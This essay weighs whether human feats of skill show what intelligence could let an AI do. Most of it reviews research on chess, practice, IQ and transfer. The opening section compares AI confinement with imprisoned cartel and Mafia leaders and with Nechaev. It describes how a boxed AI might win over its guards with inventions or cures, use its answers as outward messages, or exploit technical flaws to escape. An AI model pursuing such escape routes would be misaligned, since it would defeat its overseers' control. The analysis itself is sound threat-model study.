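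Salvatore Riina, the most powerful of the bosses, spent almost 25 years under this regime. Other men ran the Mafia during that time. One of them, Bernardo Provenzano, led it until his arrest in 2006 and abandoned Riina's bombing campaign. Yet Riina seems to have kept his title. Senior bosses did not meet to rebuild their governing commission until 2018, the year after he died. He no longer controlled what the organisation did, but he still had enough standing to make replacing him awkward.

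Isolating one leader works less well against a group such as the PCC, whose rules and positions do not depend on him. Lessing notes that when authorities in Brazil and the United States moved gang leaders from prison to prison to break up their networks, the leaders founded new branches wherever they were sent.

### Nechaev and his guards

Sergei Nechaev, a Russian revolutionary, is the strongest case against explaining all this by money and allies. A court convicted him in 1873 of murdering a fellow conspirator, and the government locked him in the most secret part of the Peter and Paul Fortress in St Petersburg. He had no cartel, no fortune and no brother managing affairs outside. But over several years in solitary confinement, he won over many of the soldiers who guarded him, and they carried letters for him.

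By early 1881 Nechaev was in touch with the People's Will, which was preparing to assassinate Tsar Alexander II. Its leaders considered rescuing him but gave priority to the assassination, which they carried out that March. The authorities later discovered what was going on and arrested the guards. Nechaev died in the fortress in 1882.

Nechaev won over his guards starting with only conversation, as a confined AI would have to. He is said to have told the soldiers that he was suffering for people like them, and to have hinted that he had powerful friends. So guards can have something to gain from a prisoner who cannot pay them, if he offers them a cause or the hope of future favour.

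But winning over the guards took him years and did not get him out. He also needed allies, and he made contact with the People's Will only after one of its members, Stepan Shiryaev, arrived in the same part of the fortress. Nobody attempted the rescue, so it cannot count as a success, though some say he would have escaped if the assassination had not come first. His case also reflects a selection effect, because the fortress held many other revolutionaries, some of them able and persuasive, and people remember Nechaev because what he did there was so unusual.

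### What a confined AI would have

In these cases, confinement failed when the prisoner had allies outside, resources to offer and guards with something to gain. Critics of Expertium's example say that Guzmán had his money and connections before he went to prison, and that Mexican prisons were easy to corrupt. Defenders concede that a boxed AI would have no money for bribes, but doubt that this would matter much. Nechaev's case partly supports them. Defenders also argue that handling a large network of people, many of them enemies, is a form of intelligence. That seems fair, but Guzmán built much of his network while he was free, and a newly built AI in a box would not have had that chance.

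A confined AI would also lack the prison gangs' main advantage. Dealers in Los Angeles pay the Mexican Mafia because they expect to end up in prison, where it would have power over them, but nobody expects to be confined with an AI. The nearest equivalent would be people who thought the AI would eventually get out and wanted it to remember that they had helped.

An AI might gain allies more easily if nobody had confined it. Some participants in the dispute expect companies and governments to put a very capable AI to work as soon as they have one. It could then hire people and spend money through the organisation using it. This is a plausible route to power, but it is an argument about whether anyone would keep the AI confined.

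The guards' interests are the most worrying part of the comparison. Guzmán could offer his guards only what his associates brought in, whereas an AI could offer useful work, such as a profitable invention or a treatment for a sick relative. A more capable AI could offer more. An AI might also escape through a technical flaw without persuading anyone, and we can learn little about that from prisons.

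The American rules for Guzmán suggest a partial defence, which is to choose carefully who may talk to the prisoner and restrict what they may pass on. These rules are easy to enforce because the government has no use for anything he might want to send out. But the owners of an AI would be keeping it running for its answers, and every answer they acted on would be a message that had reached the outside world.

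## Does an exceptional skill require exceptional intelligence?

Money and allies explain much of a cartel leader's influence, but they do little to help someone play chess without seeing the board. For individual skills like this, the main rival explanations are intelligence and practice. Psychologists who compare the two usually use the narrowest sense of intelligence, which is what mental tests measure. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) traces the dispute to Francis Galton, who noticed in 1869 that eminence ran in families and credited "natural ability". In 1930 the behaviourist John Watson argued instead that harder practice was probably the best explanation, even for genius.

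### Ten thousand hours

The modern version of Watson's view comes from the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked violinists and pianists how many hours they had practised alone. The most accomplished had averaged around 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished. Ericsson's team concluded that differences in deliberate practice could "largely" account for differences in final performance, and that the explanation need not include innate talent. Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* later popularised 10,000 hours as a magic number.

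Everyone in the debate accepts that practice can greatly improve a person's performance. In one of Ericsson's early experiments, a college student practised memorising random digits for more than 200 hours and went from recalling a typical 7 digits to recalling 79. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) accept this in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, but point out that everyone may improve with practice even if the best performers are not the ones who practised most.

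Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club how much they had studied. Those who had become masters reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of deliberate practice to reach that level. Practice presumably made all of them better, but it can't explain why one needed almost eight times as many hours as another.

Across the whole club, practice and chess rating had a correlation of 0.42. Squaring a correlation gives the "variance explained", the share of the differences between people that one measure can predict from the other. Here it is about 18%. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald calculated the same kind of figure from 88 studies in several fields:

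| Field | Variance in performance explained by deliberate practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 24% |
| Music | 23% |
| Sports | 20% |
| Education | 5% |
| Professions | 1% |
| All fields | 14% |

Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies because they did not meet his criteria for deliberate practice. Hambrick and colleagues reply that he had cited several of them, including some of his own, as evidence for his theory. They also show that he kept changing his definition, sometimes requiring a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowing performers to design it themselves.

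Ericsson's objection still has some force, because an hour of aimless repetition should not count the same as an hour with a good coach. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, he and Kyle Harwell argued that Macnamara's team had defined deliberate practice too broadly. When they kept only the studies that met stricter criteria and corrected for measurement error, practice explained more than half of the variance, according to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) similarly argue, from data on 178 chess players, that practice predicts skill better when it suits the individual.

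The best recent evidence on the quality of practice comes from *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026), which followed 44,213 players on Chess.com. Earlier studies mostly relied on people's memories of their practice, but this one used the website's records of what players did and when. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but activities close to deliberate practice were 3.61 times as efficient at raising their ratings.

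If that ratio applied evenly, 100 hours of such study would be worth about 361 hours of games. This supports Ericsson's claim that the kind of practice matters. It doesn't show how much players would still differ if they all practised equally well. Players who choose to study may also be keener or quicker to learn.

### What practice leaves unexplained

Whether practice explains 14% of the variance or 50%, the rest cannot all be attributed to intelligence, because it also includes measurement error, luck, motivation, starting age and talents specific to one field. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a finding that players who took up chess by the age of 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who started later. Early starters may have had keener parents or better coaches, which could explain some of the gap without any difference in intelligence.

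Studies of twins support the critics of the practice theory, but they don't show that general intelligence is what matters. *Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (Mosing, Madison and Pedersen, 2014) studied 10,500 Swedish twins. Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so if practice improved musical ability, the twin who had practised more should have done better, but on average the two did equally well.

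*Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory* (Ullén, 2024) found, in a study of 6,471 twins, that genes explained a larger share of the differences in skill among those who had practised more, because the other sources of difference shrank. If enough practice made innate differences irrelevant, genes should have mattered less among people who had practised a lot.

But both studies measured how well people could tell sounds apart, such as two similar melodies or pitches. Playing a violin concerto is a different skill, and no twin could learn it without practice. The genes involved may also affect hearing or musicality much more than they affect general intelligence. In *Deliberate Practice*, a review of chess research, Campitelli and Gobet concluded that a great deal of deliberate practice is necessary for expertise but not sufficient, which fits most of this evidence.

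### Test scores and chess ratings

Burgoyne and colleagues tested the link between chess skill and intelligence by combining 19 studies, with 1,779 participants, that had measured chess skill and at least one mental ability. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), 0.22 with acquired knowledge, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with processing speed. The average correlation was 0.24, so each ability explained about 6% of the variance in chess skill.

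This relationship is modest but real, although Ericsson and two colleagues wrote in 2007 that there was "no correlation" between IQ and expert performance in fields such as chess. The six results for full IQ tests had an average correlation of only 0.10, which was compatible with no relationship. But a single group of elite young players, in which the more intelligent tended to be weaker at chess, accounted for much of the low average. Without that group, the average rose to 0.24.

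The correlation with chess skill also varied by type of ability. It was strongest for numerical ability, at 0.35, followed by verbal ability at 0.19 and visuospatial ability at 0.13. Among ranked players, the visuospatial correlation was close to zero, which is consistent with blindfold players' reports that they picture the board in little detail.

The correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 among unranked players but 0.14 among ranked ones, and 0.32 among young players but 0.11 among adults. One possible reason is that experts replace reasoning with knowledge. In Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016), Hambrick suggested that a genius might become a skilled player quickly, while someone of average intelligence could get there with more time. He doubted that more time would be enough in every field. Even among highly practised pianists,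 those with better working memory were better at playing unfamiliar music from the page.

However, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of expertise. All the adults were ranked and most of the young players were not, so age and skill varied together. The measure of skill also differed, with tournament ratings used for the ranked players and chess tests for nearly all the others.

### Tall basketball players

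There is also a statistical reason to expect weaker correlations among experts. Burgoyne pointed out that height has almost no correlation with points scored among the world's best basketball players, although height matters in basketball. Nearly all of them are tall, so the sample includes few of the short people who would have shown how much height matters. This effect, called range restriction, weakens a correlation when everyone in the sample is similar on one of the variables.

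Suppose that intelligence and skill have a correlation of R in the whole population, and that researchers study a group in which the spread of intelligence is only a fraction u of the usual spread. The correlation in that group, r, will be:

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

If intelligence and skill correlate at R = 0.5, intelligence explains 25% of the variance in skill, or 25 units out of 100. In a group with half the usual spread of intelligence (u = 0.5), those 25 units fall to 6.25, because variance depends on the square of the spread. The 75 units due to other things don't change. Intelligence now explains 6.25 of 81.25 units, or 7.7%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. An extra IQ point still predicts the same increase in skill, even though the correlation has fallen by almost half.

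*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that formulas correcting for range restriction rest on two assumptions. The first is that the relationship between intelligence and skill is linear, so each extra point of intelligence goes with the same increase in skill at every level. The second is that skill varies equally among people at each level of intelligence.

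The formula also works when the group is restricted in skill, as Burgoyne and colleagues' ranked players were. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 in Arpad Elo's original design of the rating system. That gives a u of 0.74, and correcting for the restriction raises the ranked players' correlation from 0.14 to about 0.19, still well below 0.32. Raising it to 0.32 would require a standard deviation of about 350 points in the full population, which is conceivable if the population includes everyone from beginners, rated 600 to 800, to grandmasters above 2500. Range restriction may therefore explain anything from a small part of the difference to all of it.

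The basketball comparison also fits chess imperfectly. In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, the players averaged 120.5, with a standard deviation of 14.8. Their IQs therefore varied almost as much as the general population's, whereas basketball players' heights fall within a narrow band. Elite chess players may still be more alike in IQ than players in general. Howard (2009) predicted that IQ might correlate highly with chess skill over a range such as 70 to 130, but only weakly among players who all had high IQs.

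Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, add that a study of experts can rule out a relationship between ability and skill at the top only if it includes both the most skilled experts and people with the highest ability. A study of professional boxers that left out the champions, for example, would miss much of the variation in skill.

The same caution applies to practice. In a later analysis of sports, Macnamara and her colleagues found that deliberate practice explained only 1% of the variance among elite athletes. Hambrick and colleagues cite this figure against Ericsson's claim that practice still distinguished elite performers from one another. It is fair evidence against that claim, but it doesn't show that practice did little to make these athletes elite, because nearly all elite athletes have practised a great deal.

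### From a champion's skill to a champion's IQ

People often infer exceptional intelligence from an exceptional performance. The correlation between skill and intelligence can be used to estimate how far that inference is justified. Suppose a player is four standard deviations above average in chess skill, a level that about one person in 30,000 would reach if skill followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. If skill and intelligence are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.24, the player's expected intelligence is 0.24 × 4 = 0.96 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 114 (100 + 0.96 × 15).

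Individual champions' IQs would vary around that figure, with a standard deviation of about 14.6 points. Roughly one in six champions would have a below-average IQ, and about one in seven would have an IQ above 130, compared with about one in 44 people in the general population. A champion is therefore much more likely than a stranger to be very intelligent, but any given champion probably isn't that intelligent.

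The estimate depends heavily on what we assume:

| Assumptions | Expected IQ of the player |
|---|---|
| Correlation 0.24, compared with people whose average IQ is 100 | 114 |
| The same, but with a correlation of 0.10 | 106 |
| The same, but with a correlation of 0.50 | 130 |
| Correlation 0.24, compared with chess players whose average IQ is 107.5 | 122 |
| Correlation 0.24, compared with chess players whose average IQ is 120.5 | 135 |

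The last two rows matter because Burgoyne and colleagues mostly studied people who already played chess. The estimate for a player four standard deviations above other chess players should start from chess players' average IQ, which is probably higher than 100. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players scored half a standard deviation above non-players on mental tests, which gives the 107.5 in the fourth row. The 120.5 in the last row is the average from the five studies with full IQ scores. The choice of comparison group can change the estimate by about 20 points.

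All five estimates also assume that the relationship continues in a straight line to the top. Among samples with an average rating of at least 2000, the correlation between skill and fluid reasoning was −0.10, though this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the relationship does flatten out, a world champion's skill is even weaker evidence about the champion's intelligence. Measurement error, by contrast, makes the relationship look weaker than it is, but Burgoyne and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

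By the same calculation in reverse, someone with an IQ of 160, four standard deviations above average, would be expected to be only about one standard deviation above average at chess. But most people with an IQ that high have never studied chess seriously, so this estimate doesn't show how good they could become.

### The same hour, different gains

How good people can become at a skill depends partly on whether intelligence helps them get more out of practice. *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci et al., 2019) examined this using data on 90 chess players over their lifetimes. Intelligence and practice each explained 17% of the variance in ratings when modelled separately, but 47% when modelled together, according to a summary in *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess* (Meireles et al.). More intelligent players gained more from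 the same amount of practice, especially around the age of 35, when chess players tend to peak.

Two factors whose effects added together would have explained about 34% of the variation. They can explain more if one multiplies the effect of the other. Suppose one player gains 20 rating points from every 100 hours of study and another gains 10. After 100 hours they are 10 points apart, a barely noticeable gap, but after 2,000 hours they are 200 points apart. Someone who knew only their hours, or only their learning rates, would predict their ratings badly. Real progress slows as players improve, so the gap would not keep growing at this rate.

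On this account, practice can widen the differences that intelligence makes, whereas Ericsson expected it to eliminate them. Burgoyne and colleagues' weaker correlations among ranked players seem to support Ericsson, but range restriction could be hiding the effect. Ninety players are also too few to settle the question. The University of Graz, where one of Vaci's co-authors works, reports that numerical intelligence helped the players most, even in old age, but could not replace practice.

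This makes the second premise of the argument from feats, that people achieve them through intelligence, partly true for chess. A more intelligent player may get further with the same work, but still has to do the work to achieve the feat. This also suggests that intelligence in Chollet's sense, how efficiently someone learns, is closer to what matters than the level of skill a spectator sees.

### Prodigies and late developers

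*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, classical composers and chess players. Of the chess players who ranked in the world's top ten either under the age of 14 or as adults, nearly 90% were in only one of those groups. The figures for athletes were similar. If the greatest performers were simply the fastest learners, we might expect more of them to stand out from childhood.

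Even among the adult elite, the very best had often started more slowly. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those who reached the world's top three were 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points weaker at age 14. In sport, science and music, the best had also spent more time on other disciplines than the people just below them, but Güllich and colleagues had no comparable data for chess. They suggest that trying several fields may help people find one that suits them, teach them how to learn, or protect them from burnout and injury.

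Critics think that the way the samples were selected may explain much of this pattern. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who calls the negative relationship "the mechanical consequence of selection". The following invented numbers show how studying only the elite can mislead:

| | Early stars | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Children who take up the game | 100 | 10,000 |
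| Reach the adult elite | 20 | 50 |
| Reach the very top | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of reaching the very top | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share of the elite who reach the very top | 10% | 20% |

Among all the children, early stars were twenty times as likely as the others to reach the very top, but a researcher who looked only at the elite would find them half as likely to do so. The other children far outnumbered the early stars, so they made up most of the elite.

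Güllich and colleagues accept part of this. They report that athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach senior ones, although most senior competitors come from the second group because it is larger. They argue that range restriction cannot explain why the relationship becomes negative at the top. They are right about simple range restriction, which by the formula above can shrink a positive correlation but never reverse it.

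However, *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that other kinds of selection can, by themselves, make predictors of early success weaken or reverse among world-class adults. The pattern also depends strongly on how narrowly researchers define the elite.

In *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014) showed how much the choice of sample matters in chess research. They compared the international federation's database, which for years included only strong players, with the German one, which records club members from the start. Each covers about 120,000 players, but the ratings in the two barely overlap. Players enter the international database at around age 10, already rated about 1900, and improve slowly. The German players start as novices and improve much faster. A researcher with only the international records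 would miss the early learning and everyone who gave up.

The review is still good evidence that people can have exceptional careers without having been exceptional children. But it does not show that early ability is a disadvantage, and slow progress at 14 is not a sign of low intelligence. Edson Filho, a sport psychologist who was not involved in the review, also told Scientific American (*Here's how much practice you need to become the best*) that the analysis leaves out money and coaching.

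### Savants and Stephen Wiltshire

The clearest cases of exceptional skill without high general ability come from savants, people with a striking skill in one area and serious difficulties in others. Kim Peek, the American who inspired *Rain Man*, could recall the contents of thousands of books but had trouble buttoning his clothes. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert and his colleague Daniel Christensen reported that Peek's overall IQ was 87. His scores on different parts of the test ranged from very low to superior, so the overall figure does not show how much his abilities varied.

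Peek had an extraordinary memory and a below-average IQ, so an exceptional mental skill does not always require high general intelligence. His case alone does not show that this combination is common.

Stephen Wiltshire, the artist who drew New York after a helicopter flight, is a less certain example. He is autistic, did not speak as a small child and attended a special school, where his teachers encouraged his drawing. But autism is not a measure of intelligence, and difficulty with speech can make a child seem less able than he is. Wiltshire has also drawn buildings since childhood and trained at art school, so he has practised his skill, as the blindfold chess champion Timur Gareyev has.

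Expertium's claim that Wiltshire got the number of floors and windows right on every building also goes beyond the evidence. Television programmes have filmed him drawing cities from memory and compared parts of the drawings with the real buildings, and the likeness is remarkable. But nobody appears to have published a systematic count for the whole New York panorama. Most viewers check the famous landmarks and the general layout, and would not notice a missing row of windows on an office block. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, who travelled with Wiltshire and wrote about him in *An Anthropologist on Mars*, observed that the drawings contained additions and omissions and were not mechanical copies.

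Wiltshire's panoramas contain some mistakes, but few trained artists could draw a city like this after one short flight. The drawings are good evidence that visual memory and drawing can far exceed what a person's other abilities would suggest. But savant skills are mostly confined to a few areas, such as music, drawing, arithmetic, memory and working out the weekday of a given date. Negotiating with a frightened gunman or running a criminal organisation requires dealing with other people's changing plans, and savants give little reason to think that anyone could do that well without broader abilities.

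## Does mastery of one field carry over to another?

If Magnus Carlsen's skill at chess comes from a general power of mind, he should be able to use that power on other things, such as reading landscapes or calming gunmen. If it comes from what he knows about chess, he would start in those fields much like anyone else of similar intelligence. This matters for the argument from feats because only a general power would lead us to expect feats in fields nobody has thought of yet.

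In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that skill transfers between two tasks to the extent that they share components. A pianist can use her knowledge of music theory to follow a violin concerto, but she would need years of training to play it. If they were right, the benefit should shrink as the tasks become less alike, so near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

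### From one chess opening to another

Strong chess players specialise in certain openings. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving in expert chess players* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009) compared specialists in two different defences, ranging from candidate masters to grandmasters. The players had to remember positions and find good moves, both in their own defence and outside it. *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) reports that all but one player did best in their own defence. Outside it, they performed about one standard deviation worse, which in chess is 200 rating points. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent has roughly a 76% chance of winning a game.

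The specialists also thought differently outside the defence they specialised in, considering more moves but looking less far ahead. This may be partly because so much of their knowledge is specific to particular openings. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, each useful only in its own sequence. They conclude that a grandmaster outside her specialty would play only like a master.

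But a grandmaster who plays "only like a master" is still very good. If she is rated 2500 and loses 200 points, she plays at 2300, four standard deviations above the 1500 that Chassy and Gobet give as the average rating. Most of her skill has therefore transferred, though such a clear loss between two openings of the same game is surprising.

### London taxi drivers in an unfamiliar town

Licensed London taxi drivers learn more than 25,000 streets, often over four years. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (Woollett and Maguire, 2010) tested whether this expertise helps them in unfamiliar places. Twenty drivers and 18 other men watched a film of two overlapping walks through Blackrock, a town near Dublin that none of them knew. Everyone watched it four times.

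The two groups were equally good at recognising scenes and judging which landmarks were close together. The drivers were 0.77 standard deviations better at putting landmarks in the order they would pass them on a route. They also drew better maps, which included an average of nine of the 16 stretches of road, compared with between five and six for the other men. The drivers were better at combining the two walks into one layout, which is much of what taxi drivers do at work.

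This is good evidence that a navigator's skill includes more than memorised streets. It is weaker evidence that driving a taxi produced the advantage, because people who are good at learning layouts may be more likely to become taxi drivers. General intelligence doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since both groups had average scores on a reasoning test and average estimated verbal IQs.

Woollett and Maguire then gave the drivers a harder test. The drivers were told that part of London had been rebuilt, and were shown walks in which familiar streets led into new ones, which were really photographs of Bath. They drew only 34% of the new stretches of road, compared with 57% in Blackrock. On average, they included just one of the three junctions that joined the old streets to the new. One driver said it was "confusing to add them to the old London". Several recalled having the same trouble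 when the Canary Wharf district opened.

The comparison is imperfect, because the drivers saw Blackrock on film and London in a series of photographs. But expertise can also hurt chess players' performance when a new problem looks like an old one. In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?*, experts looked for the best move in positions that also contained a familiar but inferior solution. The familiar solution reduced their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, although the best players were less affected.

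The drivers' advantage also disappeared on tasks that had little to do with navigation. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), Woollett and Maguire found that taxi drivers had ordinary working memory and were worse than other people at learning new associations. For example, they took longer to learn where sixteen objects belonged on a table.

### Eighty digits, seven letters

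The clearest case of a skill that did not transfer is that of SF, a college student who learned to recall about 80 digits. Chase and Ericsson (1982, *Skill and Working Memory*) read him random digits at one per second in 264 sessions over two years. At first he could recall seven, and by the fourth day he thought he had reached his limit, but on the fifth he suddenly got past ten.

SF, a good long-distance runner, had begun to turn groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups can't be times, so he later added ages and dates, remembering 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6. He kept the groups in order by arranging them into larger groups, and those into larger ones still. At his best, he recalled 82 digits.

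To test this explanation, Chase and Ericsson gave him sequences that could not be read as running times. He had no other codes at that stage, and his performance dropped by about 20%. When every group could be a running time, it rose by more than 25%. They then taught the method to another runner, DD, who reached 68 digits.

SF's two years of practice do not seem to have enlarged his memory in general. *Can short-term memory be trained?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) reports that his span for letters stayed at seven throughout the training. DD's span for consonants did not improve either. SF could perhaps have invented a code for letters and practised that too, but he would have had to build it separately, because knowing running times such as the world record for the mile does not help with remembering consonants.

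A test that took a few minutes showed that SF's exceptional memory for digits did not extend to letters. Someone who saw only his performance with digits would naturally have credited him with an astonishing memory in general. Most famous performers have never had to take a similar test in public.

### Chess players and gamers on other tasks

Chess experts lose their advantage when a task doesn't involve chess. Gobet and colleagues cite studies in which experts' perceptual skill did not extend to remembering shapes, and their planning skill did not carry over to the Tower of London, a puzzle used to measure planning. In *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010) found that experts were better than novices at searching for objects only when the task involved chess. We should expect this if their skill rests largely on chunks.

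Later work has cast doubt on early evidence that video games are an exception. In one experiment, people who played the shooting game *Medal of Honor* for ten hours got better at spotting objects than people who had played *Tetris*. Critics replied that players may do better simply because they expect to. Gobet and colleagues tested 92 students, using an experimenter who did not know which games each student played, and found no benefit from gaming skill on either of two attention tasks. However, their "experts" were students who said they finished more than three quarters of the games they played, a standard far below professional level.

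Lu, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *The relationship between esports and cognitive function*, screened about 3,000 records and found only nine qualifying studies of serious competitors. In one, fourteen professional players of *Overwatch*, a team shooting game, were better than average at sustained attention and visual memory but 0.79 standard deviations worse at spatial working memory. In another, experts at the strategy game *League of Legends* were better at spatial working memory than weaker players. Lu and colleagues conclude that the differences are specific to particular abilities and kinds of game. Most of the studies tested players only once, so they can't show whether the games changed anyone's abilities or attracted people who already had them.

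### Lessons in chess, music and memory

Training experiments avoid that problem by comparing people who receive lessons with people who do not. *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, by Sala and Gobet, combined the results of such experiments on children and young adolescents. Overall, chess lessons appeared to raise scores in mathematics, reading and mental tests by 0.34 standard deviations, music lessons by 0.16 and memory training by 0.12.

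But many of the comparison groups carried on as usual. Children who get chess lessons also get something new and exciting, and they may try harder on the final test because people expect them to improve. A fairer experiment also gives the other children an engaging activity, making them an "active" control group. The table shows effects in standard deviations.

| Training and outcome | Compared with children who did nothing special | Compared with an active control group |
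|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, effect on other skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Memory training, effect on other skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Memory training, effect on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

On an IQ scale, 0.25 standard deviations would be nearly four points and 0.03 would be less than half a point. Only one chess study had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10. The usual claims for chess lessons therefore depend almost entirely on weaker experiments that lacked such a group.

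The last row shows that these methods can detect transfer when it happens. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, and a better comparison group hardly changed the result. In *Working memory training involves learning new skills*, Gathercole, Dunning and colleagues explain this without assuming that memory capacity increases. They suggest that trainees learn a routine, such as a way of repeating a list backwards, and can reuse it when another task has the same format.

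Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), extended the analysis to adults, older people and video games, with 332 samples and almost 22,000 participants. After they allowed for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the average far transfer was zero, both overall and for every age group and kind of training. They point out that a typical study had about 20 people in each group, but that a reliable test for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would need about 175. The large benefits reported in some small studies were probably due to chance.

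These experiments measured the effects of fairly short programmes as soon as they ended, so they can't rule out that ten years of chess or school has effects that a term of lessons lacks. The studies of taxi drivers and chess masters cover many years of practice, but they can't separate practice from talent. The two kinds of evidence have mostly different weaknesses, and both suggest that a skill helps with similar tasks and very little beyond them.

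### Why abilities still go together

Scores on different mental tests are correlated, a pattern that g summarises. This evidence is equally solid and seems to support the opposite conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gives the example of the SAT, the American college admission test, on which verbal and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between the strength of a person's right and left hands is only slightly higher, at 0.76.

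Some people also reach the top in more than one field. Mark Taimanov was one of the strongest chess players in the world in the 1950s and 1960s, and had a second career as a concert pianist. If skills were completely separate, people like him should be extremely rare.

Both sets of findings can be true, because abilities can be correlated across people without one causing the other. Astral Codex Ten lists genes, health, childhood nutrition and the quality of schooling among the things that could affect many abilities at once. Similarly, people with strong arms usually have strong legs, but exercising only the arms does little to strengthen the legs.

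Suppose that 72% of the variation in verbal scores comes from causes that affect mathematics scores equally, and the other 28% from causes that affect only verbal scores, such as time spent on vocabulary. If the variation in mathematics scores divides the same way, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.72.

Two students, Anna and Ben, both score one standard deviation above average on the verbal test. We know nothing else about Anna, so our best guess is that she is 0.72 standard deviations above average in mathematics. Ben was average at both until he spent a year memorising vocabulary, so our best guess is that he is still average in mathematics. Anna's verbal score is evidence about the shared causes, but Ben's improvement came from the vocabulary he memorised. Training experiments study people like Ben, while correlations mostly describe people like Anna.

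The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how often one person should excel at two unrelated skills. If each skill has a correlation of 0.5 with intelligence, and the skills have nothing else in common, their correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If scores also follow a joint normal distribution and everyone has trained in both skills, champions who are four standard deviations above average at the first skill will on average be one standard deviation above the mean at the second. About one in 800 of them will also be a champion at the second skill, compared with about one in 30,000 people in general.

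So a shared factor can make double champions nearly forty times as common as they would be by chance, but almost every champion still has only one title. With the weaker correlation of 0.24 that researchers found between chess skill and several mental abilities, the figure falls to about one in 12,000. Real cases will be rarer still, since few people have time to train seriously for two careers. Sala and colleagues similarly attribute success in several fields to some people learning faster than others, not to skill carrying over from one field to another.

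Astral Codex Ten reports that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, and describes this as surprisingly low for the best chess player on earth but surprisingly high for someone selected only for chess. Both readings are consistent with a factor shared across fields that contributes to chess skill but does not account for most of it.

### What else have the five performers done?

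Expertium lists five feats, each by a different person. This alone proves little, because a writer who wanted variety would probably choose different people anyway. But if a general ability were strong enough to produce such feats, at least some of the five people should have achieved a second feat of this kind.

Carlsen comes closest to showing that mastery carries over. In December 2019 he briefly led the official Fantasy Premier League, a football prediction game with around seven million entrants. This success outside chess suggests that he is good at weighing probabilities, but the game also depends a good deal on luck, and he follows football closely.

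Stephen Wiltshire is known for his drawing, but he also has a gift for music. Oliver Sacks described both in the same book. Music and drawing are both common savant skills, so these look more like two separate talents than one general ability.

The other three have mostly used the same skill in new places. Trevor Rainbolt works out where strangers' family photographs were taken, as he does with Street View scenes. Chris Voss teaches his negotiating techniques to business people, who also have to listen to an opponent and earn some trust. Joaquín Guzmán's organisation had been digging smuggling tunnels under the American border for years before it dug the one he used to escape from prison. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected this, because the old and new tasks share many components.

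None of the five is known to have matched his famous feat in an unrelated field. Given the calculation above, we should expect this even if all of them are highly intelligent, so it is not evidence that they lack general ability. It does count against the stronger claim that their ability is general enough to replace years of practice, since someone with such an ability could learn a second feat in a few months.

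A better test, which nobody seems to have tried, would measure how fast masters of one field learn another. Researchers could teach GeoGuessr to Carlsen and a group of beginners his age, then compare their scores after 100 hours. His chess results can't show whether he has a general ability, but a large lead in GeoGuessr would be evidence that he does.

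## Can one AI system hold many expert skills at once?

Magnus Carlsen would probably need years to become a GeoGuessr champion, and years more to become a hostage negotiator. Even if chess helped him with neither, he could learn both if he lived long enough. Defenders of the argument from feats use this point when critics object that the feats show only narrow practice. They can grant that practice explains much of what people do, because a machine does not have to fit its practice into one lifetime. Their reply goes like this:

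1. A person needs years of practice to become an expert, and so has time for only a few fields.
2. Developers can train one AI model in many fields.
3. They can copy the trained model, and every copy has all of its skills.
4. They can run many copies at once.
5. One system could therefore do what Rainbolt, Carlsen and Voss do, in thousands of places at the same time.

Some of this has already happened, and some is extrapolation:

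| Claim about AI | Already observed | Still extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| One model can have many skills | Models handle law, medicine, mathematics and programming, and the best locate photographs nearly as well as champions | One model could match the best person in every field |
| Copies keep the skills | Developers run identical copies of a model on many machines | Little |
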